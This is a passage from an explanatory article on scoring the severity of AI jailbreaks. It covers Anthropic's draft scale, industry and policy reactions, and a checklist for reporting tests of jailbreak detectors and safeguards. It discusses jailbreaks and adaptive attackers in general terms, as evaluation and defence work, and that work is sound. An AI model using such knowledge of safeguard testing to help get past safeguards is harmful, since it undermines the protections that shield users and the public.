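| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | A method that is already public |

A score of zero for capability gain ends the process at CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level, for example if the developer has no quick fix or the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, but they can't lower it.

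Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would receive a serious rating. If a model found it today, the rating would be CJS-0 because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, even though the model's output would be essentially the same.

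A severity score should therefore include a date. It also depends on other companies, because a jailbreak of one model becomes less severe when a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix one jailbreak, but if every developer reasoned this way, each could point to the others as a reason to do little.

Anthropic had an interest in this rule, because the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably score zero for capability gain under it. By Anthropic's account, that jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models.

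Early reactions favoured a common scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea to CVSS, the system security teams use to score software flaws. It argues that a problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard way to describe severity, so that organisations know what to deal with first. According to Quartz, Anthropic was developing its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CNAS wants the US government to have its own process for receiving jailbreak reports and assessing their severity. That would help with the disputes Gleave describes, because a shared scale does little for an outside tester if the developer still chooses the score.

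*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum followed in November with a broader industry proposal, a jailbreak rating system in the style of CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

Anthropic's draft doesn't separately rate how often a jailbreak works. A severity level therefore can't replace an attack success rate, and a test report should give both.

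### What a test report should state

Researchers already have a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, called STREAM, which GovAI lists among its 2025 publications. For a detector that acts before the reply, a reader would need at least the following:

- What the detector reads, including whether it sees earlier turns and the model's replies to them, and how long an input it accepts.
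- Whether it acted before the first harmful reply in each attack. A correct label for the whole conversation isn't enough.
- Who wrote the attacks and when, whether the detector trained on similar ones, and whether a failed attempt counts.
- Where the benign conversations came from, how long they were, and how many of them were hard negatives.
- The threshold, the data used to choose it, and the attacks missed at several false refusal rates, with the number of cases behind every percentage.
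- False refusals per request and per conversation, with separate figures for hard negatives and for each language.
- The detector's results alone and in combination with the protected model.
- How long adaptive attackers worked, what feedback they got, what they found and how severe it was.
- Who ran the test, which version they tested, and whether users get the same version with the same settings.

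Zhang and colleagues report much of this for Conf-Guard, including the timing, which Hu and colleagues leave out. Neither team reports how well its detector works against an attacker who can see what it blocks.
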